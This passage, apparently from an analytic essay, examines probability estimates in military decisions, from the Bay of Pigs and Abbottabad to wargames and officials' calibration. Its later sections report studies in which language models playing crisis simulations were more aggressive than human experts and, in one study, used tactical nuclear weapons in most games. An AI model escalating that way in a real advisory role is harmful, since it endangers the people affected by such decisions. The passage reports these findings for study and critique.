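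Kennedy had also found the invasion easier to accept because the exiles were supposed to be able to escape into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But swamps surrounded the beaches at the Bay of Pigs, and the mountains were 80 miles away. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. According to the State Department summary, however, Bissell told him on 29 March that a defeated force would have to withdraw from Cuba altogether. Even so, an official inquiry found that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced the president and his senior officials. The brigade was hardly ready for guerrilla warfare. Some 375 original members had learned it, but the brigade received no such training once it had formed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961).

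This mistake may have mattered more than the vague wording. Suppose Kennedy valued success at 100 and a failure that ended with guerrillas in the mountains at only minus 20. The invasion would then be worth trying at any probability above one in six, so even Gray's 30 percent would justify it. If failure meant a public defeat, valued at minus 200, the threshold would be two thirds, and 30 percent would be far too low.

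Kennedy's remaining doubts largely disappeared on 13 April, when Colonel Jack Hawkins, the brigade's main military adviser, telegraphed that he shared its leaders' confidence. Kennedy then reduced the first air strike on Castro's planes and canceled the second. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April and soon faced 20,000 Cuban troops. The invasion collapsed within three days, with 114 exiles dead and 1,189 captured. The CIA's inspector general later found no intelligence evidence that Cubans would have joined the invaders in significant numbers, according to the National Security Archive (2026). The defeat is strong evidence of poor planning, but it doesn't show whether "fair chance" was a reasonable description of the Trinidad plan.

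### "Low probability" of war in 1973

On 5 October 1973 Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian forces in emergency positions along the Suez Canal but still judged the probability of war to be low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. The analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone. They interpreted the troop movements to fit this theory.

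An earlier alarm had made Israeli military intelligence and its estimates more credible. Military intelligence also rated war unlikely in the spring of 1973, when Israel mobilized some forces as a precaution, and no war came. That was weak evidence for its theory, and the mobilization may have affected what Egypt did.

An estimate of "low" was too vague for Israel's leaders to decide whether to call up the reserves. Suppose being caught without the reserves would do 50 times as much harm as calling them up. A call-up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war exceeds 2 percent, and "low" could mean 1 percent or 10. The leaders put the regular army on high alert but did not call up most of the reserves until the morning of the attack. More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died in the three weeks of war.

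### Numbers for Israel's foreign minister in 1975

The failure damaged confidence in military intelligence, and in early 1975 the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted an analysis of his own. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt. The CIA warned of dire consequences if the talks failed, but Allon was sceptical. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes how Zvi Lanir, who led a new research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, tried to help.

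They listed 22 events that might worry a leader, including war with Syria, expulsion from the United Nations and the fall of Jordan's government. Each event had to pass the clairvoyance test. Interviewers then spent about three hours with each of 19 ministry analysts, academics and other officials, asking how likely each event was by the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded, and if they failed in each of four ways. To turn beliefs into numbers, the interviewers had people choose between betting on the event and betting on a wheel of fortune.

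The final report ran to fewer than 2,000 words. Its main warning was that war would become more likely if the talks failed. The ministry's director-general replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." The remark shocked the researchers. If a new war killed as many Israeli soldiers as the last one, a rise of ten percentage points in the probability of war would mean about 230 more expected deaths. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting". He said the report had helped him because a few of its judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder.

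When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report decades later, they found the probabilities were poor. Many were implausibly close to 50 percent. The experts also seemed to have answered an easier question than the one the interviewers asked. They had considered whether failed talks would directly cause an event, and so missed indirect effects. For example, they thought failure would make war more likely but would not affect the survival of Jordan's government, although a war would surely have endangered it.

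A staff comparing courses of action has to make the same kind of judgment. Suppose failed talks raise the chance of war from 10 to 20 percent, and Jordan's government has a 25 percent chance of falling if there is war and a 5 percent chance if there isn't. Failed talks then raise the government's chance of falling from 7 to 9 percent, even if they have no direct effect on Jordan. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but experts might also have ignored a two-point difference because they thought in round numbers.

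Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis after seeing how little interest the leaders took in the numbers. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since it involved only two readers and one flawed set of estimates. Neither reader had seen a track record that showed the forecasters could be trusted.

### Arrow's weather forecasts

Leaders may also keep using forecasts they know to be useless. The economist Kenneth Arrow served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. In a 1992 essay, he recalled that some colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians in the unit checked the forecasts and found them no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop, but the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good and needed them for planning. The account relies on Arrow's memory of events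 about half a century earlier.

The general had a point, because staffs who order fuel and clothing separately need to plan for the same weather. But the usual weather for the month would have served that purpose as well, without implying that anyone knew what the weather would be. A planner who moves an attack to a supposedly dry day gains nothing and may give up an advantage such as a favourable tide.

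### The compound in Abbottabad, 2011

President Obama got many probability estimates before the raid on Osama bin Laden. American intelligence had followed a suspected former courier of bin Laden's to a compound in Abbottabad. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, much of the evidence was also consistent with the compound housing another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse.

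Most of what the public knows about the estimates comes from journalists' reconstructions and officials' later interviews, which do not fully agree. In the version Friedman and Zeckhauser use, the CIA team leader put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95 percent, most people said about 80, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Malvesti (2012), in *Policy Considerations in Combating Terrorism*, reports a CIA estimate of 60 to 70 percent. A separate review group, or red team, gave 40 to 60 percent only days before the decision.

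The advisers had mostly seen the same evidence. Morell, who had taken part in the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, said they disagreed more because of their past experience than because of the intelligence they had seen. Some colleagues thought the team leader had read the evidence too optimistically.

The weight the red team's estimate deserved depends on the team's instructions. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the team as a devil's advocate that was told to be sceptical, and say Obama should have discounted its estimate. Malvesti describes independent analysts who took a fresh look at the evidence. The two accounts may refer to different groups. A fresh look deserves more weight than an assigned objection, but it still adds less than new evidence would.

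Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, recalled that the red team's estimate surprised some senior officials, who had thought the prospects were better. Another aide, Ben Rhodes, described "a deflation in the room". But Michael Leiter, who organized the review, told Obama that even 40 percent was 38 points higher than their confidence about bin Laden's whereabouts had been over the previous ten years. He added that if they passed up this chance, they might wait a long time for another as good.

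Obama concluded that the odds were about even and approved the raid.

All these percentages describe whether bin Laden was in the compound. They leave out whether American forces could reach it, find him and get out. The chance of a successful raid is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{he is there}) \times P(\text{raid succeeds} \mid \text{he is there})$$

The published accounts cited here give no number for the second factor. If it was 80 percent, Obama's even odds that bin Laden was there imply a 40 percent chance of success, and an estimate of 69 percent implies 55 percent. These figures also leave out how bad each kind of failure would have been. Finding an empty house and leaving quietly would have done much less harm than losing soldiers in a fight with Pakistani forces.

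The two kinds of uncertainty also need different remedies. More surveillance might show who lived in the house, while rehearsals and spare helicopters improve the chance of getting in and out. In 1980 President Carter sent a force to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Helicopter breakdowns forced its commander to abort the mission, and eight servicemen then died in a collision on the ground. A helicopter also crashed in Abbottabad, but the team completed the raid and killed bin Laden. Commanders who receive a single "chance of success" from an AI adviser should ask how much of the doubt is about the target and how much is about the operation.

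### One number or a range

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have given him one probability. They ask readers to imagine two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. Someone who draws from one urn without knowing which it is has a 60 percent chance of getting red. By the same logic, an adviser who finds 40 and 80 percent equally plausible should say 60 percent, and one who finds the higher figure twice as credible should say 67 percent. A leader who acts as if the chance were lower is giving the pessimistic figure extra weight without saying so.

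Their method gives 69 percent for Abbottabad, the simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95, so Obama's figure of about 50 seems too low to them. They suggest that he leaned towards caution, or fell back on even odds as people often do when a question seems complicated.

But the average depends on choices the method leaves open. Using 30 percent as the lowest estimate gives 66 percent. Dropping the lowest estimate as devil's advocacy gives 78, and averaging the midpoints of Malvesti's two ranges gives about 58. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that somebody must judge each adviser's credibility, and would rather have the analysts do it than the president. That seems right, since the analysts know more about how their colleagues reached their figures. But the final number then contains judgments the president cannot see unless somebody explains them.

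Averaging also goes wrong when advisers hold different evidence. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40 percent. Averaging gives 35 percent. But if the two clues are independent, combining them by Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent, because each clue would have raised the other analyst's estimate. Before combining the odds from two AI advisers, a staff would need to know whether the advisers drew on the same data.

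The economists John Kay and Mervyn King share Obama's complaint that the numbers hid uncertainty. In their reading, when Obama called the question "50-50", he meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound, not that the chance was 0.5.

Obama's words partly support both readings. In a television interview that Malvesti quotes, he said he "thought it was only 50-50 that Bin Ladin was there" and still found the raid worthwhile. That sounds like a probability that he weighed against the stakes. But in another interview, a week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" and said that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* includes that remark and a warning from Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, that a figure such as 67 percent sounds more precise than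 the evidence allows. Obama was probably giving an approximate number for a belief that was itself imprecise.

Kay and King are right that the bare numbers hid the important reasons behind them. An estimate of 60 percent from a man worried about repeating the Iraq mistake means something different from one based on a new intercept. But removing the numbers would not have given Obama those reasons, and he would still have had to judge whether the chance was good enough. Friedman's suggested briefing addresses much of their objection. He would have told the president that the chance was 65 percent, that individual estimates ran from 40 to 95 percent, and that further work was unlikely to change these figures much.

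The last part of that briefing matters because a leader can often wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser offer three imaginary forecasts of how an estimate of 70 percent might change within a month. The table adds a value of 100 for a raid that finds bin Laden and two possible losses for one that does not. For simplicity, the figures leave out the chance that the raid fails when he is there and any harm from delay.

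| What analysts might conclude within a month | Gain from waiting if an empty compound costs 200 | Gain from waiting if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of 60, 70 and 80 percent | 6.7 | 0 |
| 75 percent chance of rising to 80, 20 percent chance of falling to 50, 5 percent chance of ruling him out | 20 | 2.5 |
| 35 percent chance of confirming he is there, 15 percent chance of ruling him out, 50 percent chance of no change | 30 | 7.5 |

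Every row starts from the same 70 percent probability, and a label such as "medium confidence" could fit any of them. But if raiding an empty compound counts as a loss of 200, waiting is worth more than four times as much in the bottom row as in the top row. If it counts as a loss of 50, waiting is worth nothing in the top row, because the president would order the raid whatever the analysts concluded.

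Friedman and Zeckhauser write that nobody presented the intelligence to Obama in this way. At least one adviser, Leiter, did think in these terms. He told Malvesti that better intelligence was unlikely, and that this had swayed him significantly towards supporting the raid. Each week of delay also gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance.

A single estimate would probably have made the meetings clearer without changing the result. Obama thought the raid worthwhile at even odds, so he would presumably have approved it at 58, 69 or 78 percent too. If his threshold had been 65 percent, the choice of number would have mattered, and Kay and King's objection would be stronger, because the decision would have depended on how somebody weighted four opinions. Controlled experiments are a better way to learn whether leaders generally decide better with numbers or with words.

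### What famous cases can show

The well-documented case of the Bay of Pigs shows that a numerical estimate can get lost before it reaches a leader. Officers calculated odds of 85 to 15 against surprise, but the Joint Chiefs still gave the president a hopeful summary. An AI adviser's estimate could get lost in the same way if a staff officer changed "30 percent, provided the bridge is intact" to "a fair chance".

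Famous failures cannot show how often agencies underestimate a danger, because people study them for having gone wrong. Suppose an agency gives each of 1,000 possible attacks a 5 percent chance, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated. About 50 attacks will still occur, and to a historian who studies only those, the agency will seem to have dismissed the danger every time. If the true chance was 10 percent, about 100 attacks will occur, and each may look much the same as before. To tell the two situations apart, the historian also needs to count the possible attacks that did not happen.

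Those quieter cases lead to fewer books and inquiries, and some have no outcome against which to check the estimate. If Kennedy had read "fair chance" as Gray intended and cancelled the Bay of Pigs landing, nobody could have checked Gray's estimate of 30 percent.

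## Wargames and the expectations they create

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. Players, usually in opposing teams, act as commanders or governments and issue orders each turn. Umpires decide what the orders achieve, and the players respond to the new situation. A computer can repeat a simulated battle thousands of times, but a wargame occupies experts for hours or days, so most wargames produce only one or a few results.

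Wargame umpires can settle a fight in several ways. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes how umpires in early Kriegsspiel, a Prussian officers' game of the 1820s, used tables and dice to work out results such as the effect of cannon fire on a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. The US Naval War College's handbook calls adjudication by fixed rules and data "rigid" and adjudication by professional judgement "free". In "semi-rigid" adjudication, the rules give a result that the lead umpire may change. Fixed rules limit an umpire's bias, but they don't cover moves that their writers didn't foresee.

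Whatever the method, the umpire has great power. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the umpire the dominant player, because everyone else can respond only to the situation the umpire describes.

Practitioners commonly say that wargames explore decisions and do not predict outcomes. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) treats them as a way to study how people think in strategic situations. Downes-Martin wants their main product to be the players' reasoning rather than their decisions. A team that loses because its only port closes on the third day learns that its plan depends on the port, but not how likely the port is to close.

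League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, give further reasons for caution in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Players differ in background and vary from day to day, and a game pushes them to act more than a real crisis would. League and Dawson would like some wargames to be run as scientific experiments, with controlled conditions and many repetitions. They found that most games described as analytic do not yet meet that standard.

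### The games before Midway

In early May 1942 Japanese naval officers met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to wargame their next Pacific operations, including an attack on Midway Atoll. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided. During the Midway game, American bombers from the atoll attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next operation's game. A month later, in the real battle, American aircraft sank both ships and the force's other two carriers.

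The best-known account is in a 1955 book on the battle by Okumiya himself and the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida. They present the episode as a sign of the overconfidence that led to defeat, and many later writers have followed them. Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), is less critical of Ugaki. An umpire may reasonably overrule dice that give an implausible result, and in the real battle the bombers based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, which were sunk by planes from American carriers. On this view, the planners' worse mistake was to neglect a question Ugaki had raised during the games. He asked what the force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and got a vague answer. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in *Shattered Sword* (2005), are more critical of the games as a whole, which they think served to approve a plan the navy had already chosen.

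Ugaki may have been right about the bombers and still have left his officers too confident. The bombers' actual results were closer to three hits than to nine, but losing two carriers in the game would have warned the officers better than losing one. Bringing back the *Kaga* made sense if the officers wanted to practise the next operation at full strength, but it meant that the completed series of games could not be treated as evidence that the plans would succeed. A commander who hears only that the fleet took Midway in the game does not know that an umpire changed a result. Wargaming guides that Epstein cites advise umpires to record the assumptions and reasons behind their rulings, which would let a commander see both the nine hits and the three.

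### Confidence and attack in a simulated crisis

*Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, examines whether confidence is linked to aggression. About 200 volunteers played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, each predicted how they would rank among all the players. The researchers recorded who attacked and measured testosterone in saliva samples.

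If 200 players judge themselves accurately, their predicted ranks average about 100. The volunteers' average prediction was better than that, so as a group they were overconfident. Those who expected to do better were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. People with more testosterone had higher expectations across the whole sample, but not among men alone or women alone, so some other difference between the sexes could explain the link. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports a later game in which players with more testosterone were more aggressive. The two results are compatible, because testosterone could affect aggression without affecting how well people expect to do.

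The 2006 experiment does not show that confidence caused the attacks, because a competitive person might both predict a high rank and enjoy attacking. To learn whether an AI adviser's optimistic estimate makes commanders more aggressive, researchers would have to show players randomly assigned estimates of their chance of winning and compare how often they attack. The volunteers also had far less to lose than a commander does.

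### How a game becomes a forecast

Most American wargames about a conflict with China are classified, so the public hears only brief remarks about them. David Ochmanek, an analyst at RAND, said in 2019 that in games against Russia and China the United States "gets its ass handed to it". General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American officer, said that in another game the American approach to fighting had "failed miserably" against an aggressive team playing China. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, quote both remarks and complain that outsiders cannot see the assumptions behind such games.

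A capable, aggressive opponent is useful in a wargame because it finds weaknesses in a plan. Losing to one shows that the plan can be beaten, but not how likely the real enemy is to try the same moves or carry them out well. A listener could easily take remarks about such losses as forecasts of defeat.

Cancian and his co-authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, wanted a public game that directly addressed whether China could conquer Taiwan by invasion in 2026. The players included retired officers and think-tank experts, according to Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks of war. The umpires followed rules based partly on past operations and partly on the chance that a given weapon hits its target,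 as Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains.

The CSIS team played the game 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but Cancian and colleagues stress that the defenders lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of servicemembers.

News coverage turned these results into a forecast of whether China would invade, as in The Debrief's headline "A Chinese invasion of Taiwan becomes less likely after recent war games." The games simulated what would happen if China did invade, and Cancian and colleagues took no position on how likely a war was. The results could make war less likely if Chinese leaders believed them, but the games did not test that.

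### What 18 wins in 24 games would mean

Suppose the defenders had won 18 of 24 games. The real results do not divide so neatly, because some games ended in stalemate. If the games were independent repetitions of the same scenario, the 95 percent interval for the defenders' win rate would run from roughly 55 to 88 percent, though a reader might take the result as a 75 percent chance of winning the war. A commander who required at least a two-thirds chance of winning could not tell from these games whether the odds were good enough.

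The games would probably contain less information than that, since they share rules, weapons data and some of the same players. Statisticians often describe this loss with an effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. With a correlation of 0.2, 24 games give about as much information as four independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 31 to 95 percent. As with repeated computer simulations, this interval covers only the win rate in the game.

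CSIS also varied the scenario between games. Three games used the base assumptions, and the other 21 used altered ones. Eighteen were "pessimistic", with conditions that favoured China, such as a late American response or an important American missile that could not hit ships. The Debrief reports that none of the 18 ended in a clear Chinese victory and that three (17 percent) ended in a clear Chinese defeat.

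Pooling wargames run under different assumptions gives a win percentage that depends on how many games the designers ran under each set. Suppose the defenders' true win rate is 90 percent under base assumptions and 70 percent under pessimistic ones. The average win rate would be 72.5 percent with three base games and 21 pessimistic ones, but 87.5 percent with 21 base games and three pessimistic ones.

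To get a meaningful average, someone has to judge how likely each set of assumptions is. If the base assumptions have a 70 percent chance of being right, the defenders' chance is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84 percent. The games can help estimate the defenders' chance under each set of assumptions, but the weights must come from intelligence about missiles, allies and readiness. A staff could usefully show the commander all these numbers instead of only the 84.

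The designers had good reason to vary the assumptions. Repeating the base scenario 24 times would have given a more precise win rate for one imagined war. The variations helped show which conditions mattered most, including some that governments can change before a war.

CSIS has since run other games on Taiwan, including 26 on a Chinese blockade (CSIS, *Report Launch*). In a series about nuclear weapons, three games ended in a nuclear holocaust, according to text reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024). The share of games that ended this way is not the probability of such a disaster. Players felt the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when China's invasion was close to failing, so the share depends on how often the scenarios led to that point. The three games are still useful examples of how a conventional war could turn nuclear.

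### Language models as umpires

Because expert players and umpires are scarce, wargamers have begun to use language models in their place. Epstein tested the models as umpires in September 2026, using 378 actions from nine games about a cyber incident. The players followed a fixed script, and every action came with a claimed chance of success. The umpire turned that claim into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the die rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

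In one case a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success, and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the strength of the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was allowed to use its own judgement, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

Epstein also had the same AI umpires judge every action again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

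| AI umpire | Semi-rigid: umpire adjusts the rulebook's number | Free: umpire sets its own number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 2.9 percent | 15.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 percent | 13.5 percent |

An AI umpire reversed itself on about one action in seven under free adjudication. Replacing one AI with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than these reversals would explain, but nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Wargamers who want consistent rulings should therefore consider the umpire's instructions before choosing a model. Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which were right.

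Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 outcomes, but the total rose only to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. A staff using such a game to compare plans could see much the same overall success rate even if the winning plan depended on the umpire. The spread of opinion within the panel also did not show which rulings were fragile.

Players claimed a 58.5 percent chance of success on average, but the rulebook's bonuses for arguments and resources raised the actual average to 74.3 percent. In the example above, the bonus of 2 raised a claimed 60 percent chance to 70 percent. A win probability taken from these games would therefore partly reflect how much the rulebook's author thought a good argument was worth.

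### Language models as players

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was framed.

Newer comparisons use more recent models but weaker human benchmarks. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of American business students received. The four games covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action for its country or organisation. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33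 percent of the time in the second round.

Second-round agreement was close to chance, since each choice had three to six options and random picks would have matched the students' choices about 17 to 33 percent of the time. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. But the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt asked the models for both rounds at once, so the models may have been answering a different question. The study also had no second group of students for each role, so it could not measure how often people agree with each other.

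In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) had experts judge an AI player rather than make the same decisions. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, stopped Arctic oil exports and staged media footage. These moves split the allies, with some wanting to keep pressing and others urging restraint.

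The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found much of this realistic, especially the AI's use of deniable pressure. But the specialists thought the AI was too logical. It never made the nuclear threats or took the disproportionate risks they would expect from the Kremlin. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on natural gas, which Russia does not ship there. Wolfe points out that the instructions penalised escalation, so the AI's restraint may have come from the prompt. The game ran only once, so nobody knows whether the AI would be as cautious again. A commander who rehearsed only against this opponent could become too confident in a plan that would fail against an enemy who takes more risks.

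Payne's own experiment gave very different results. Leading AI models played against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to Panda and Reddie. They argue that games played only by AI reveal far more about the models than about how people would fight a nuclear war.

League and Dawson suspect the design of the game matters too. In their own game between two nuclear powers, the AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's game, theirs let players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate these effects.

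In earlier research, rewording a prompt or simply running it again changed models' decisions in a crisis, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Results can also vary too little. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was repeating history. A staff that counted those games would put the chance of invasion at 100 percent, with no variation to suggest that anything was wrong.

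### Officers working with machine advice

Language models can also fill a staff role in a wargame, the role closest to that of an AI adviser. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The participating officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a game about the Pacific, the instructors discouraged one team from using the AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan. The team built its thinking around the plan, which looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw about half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

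The team's behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, and it happened without any probability attached to the plan. The players seem to have treated a fluent answer as a sign that somebody had checked the details. A stated 80 percent chance of success might have strengthened that impression, or it might have prompted someone to ask where the number came from.

The other exercise concerned a Chinese cyber-attack. The students, who were Army strategists, wrote policy proposals that were much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to possibilities outside its data. One omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the students missed the same point. The exercise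 does show that a second opinion is of little use when the adviser and the staff overlook the same things. The facilitator might have got more from both by asking them to list what the scenario had left out.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not describe a comparison team that received the same flawed plan from a human colleague. People often stick with the first plan they see, whoever wrote it, so the Pacific game cannot show how much of the team's reluctance to change the plan came from trust in the machine.

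## How accurately officials judge probabilities

Commanders often have little but their own sense of the odds to check an AI adviser's estimate against. The largest public test of that sense among officials is Friedman's 2025 study, which draws on surveys of 1,894 people studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part.

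Each survey asked officials to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials made 63,130 judgments in all.

When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering "50 percent" to everything.

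The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. When they answered 90 percent, their average Brier score was about 0.354, worse than the 0.245 they would have scored by answering 57 percent. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of participants would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

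Members of the public who took one of the War College surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did better. Events they rated at 95 percent happened about 85 percent of the time, while statements the officials rated at 95 percent were true 62 percent of the time. But the volunteers answered different questions, and Friedman had told the officials not to look anything up.

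### The bias towards false positives

The officials made bigger errors when they thought a statement was probably true. Statements they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points, while the gap at 90 percent was 33 points. To check whether the questions' wording caused this, Friedman wrote some of them in two opposite versions. Half the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent on 244 of them.

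Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. A staff could therefore change its own estimate without noticing, just by asking about failure instead of success. Suppose officers who are asked for a plan's chance of success say 60 percent on average. With the same bias, officers who are asked for its chance of failure would say about 50 percent instead of 40, which implies a 50 percent chance of success.

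Judging a single hypothesis encourages this error. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman recommends estimating a separate chance for each possible use, including centrifuges and rockets. Because the figures must add up to 100 percent, an analyst can raise one only by lowering another.

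### Words, forecasts and quick answers

Some officials answered in words from the scale that US intelligence agencies use, and they were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. Overconfidence was greater in the 2,546 forecasts than in answers to questions of fact, though Friedman could not ensure that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

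The study measures quick, individual intuition. Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and a commander usually has a staff to argue with. Still, commanders in a fast-moving battle may have time for little except intuition. The choice of questions could also affect the results, because a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. Reversing the wording of the questions does not solve that problem, but Friedman found similar results in virtually every subset of them.

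Few of the published examples resemble a win probability. One of the closest asked whether Iraqi forces would retake Ramadi or Mosul within six months. Officers might judge the chances of an attack by their own brigade more accurately than questions like that because they know the unit, or less accurately because they want it to succeed.

### Audits of real forecasts

Professional analysts have often done much better in their written work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and their managers reviewed these numbers. Outside experts later judged the outcomes. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the base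 rate.

The Canadians' main fault was underconfidence: their probabilities were too close to 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that raises the odds to a power:

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{a}$$

Here *f* is the stated probability, *t* is the corrected one and *a* is a number chosen to fit the record. A value of *a* above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. The best value was 2.2, which turns a 75 percent forecast into about 92 percent. The correction cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, although Mandel and Barnes tested it on the same forecasts they had used to choose *a*.

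Friedman's officials would need a value far below 1, about 0.13 to correct their 90 percent answers and about 0.34 to correct their 10 percent answers. Because of the false-positive bias, no single value would correct both.

American audits have produced differing results. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) covers eight commercial reports and the declassified judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so reviewers inferred a probability for each forecast, and experts who had not seen the forecasts judged the outcomes. The 144 forecasts were slightly overconfident, with an average error of about ten percentage points.

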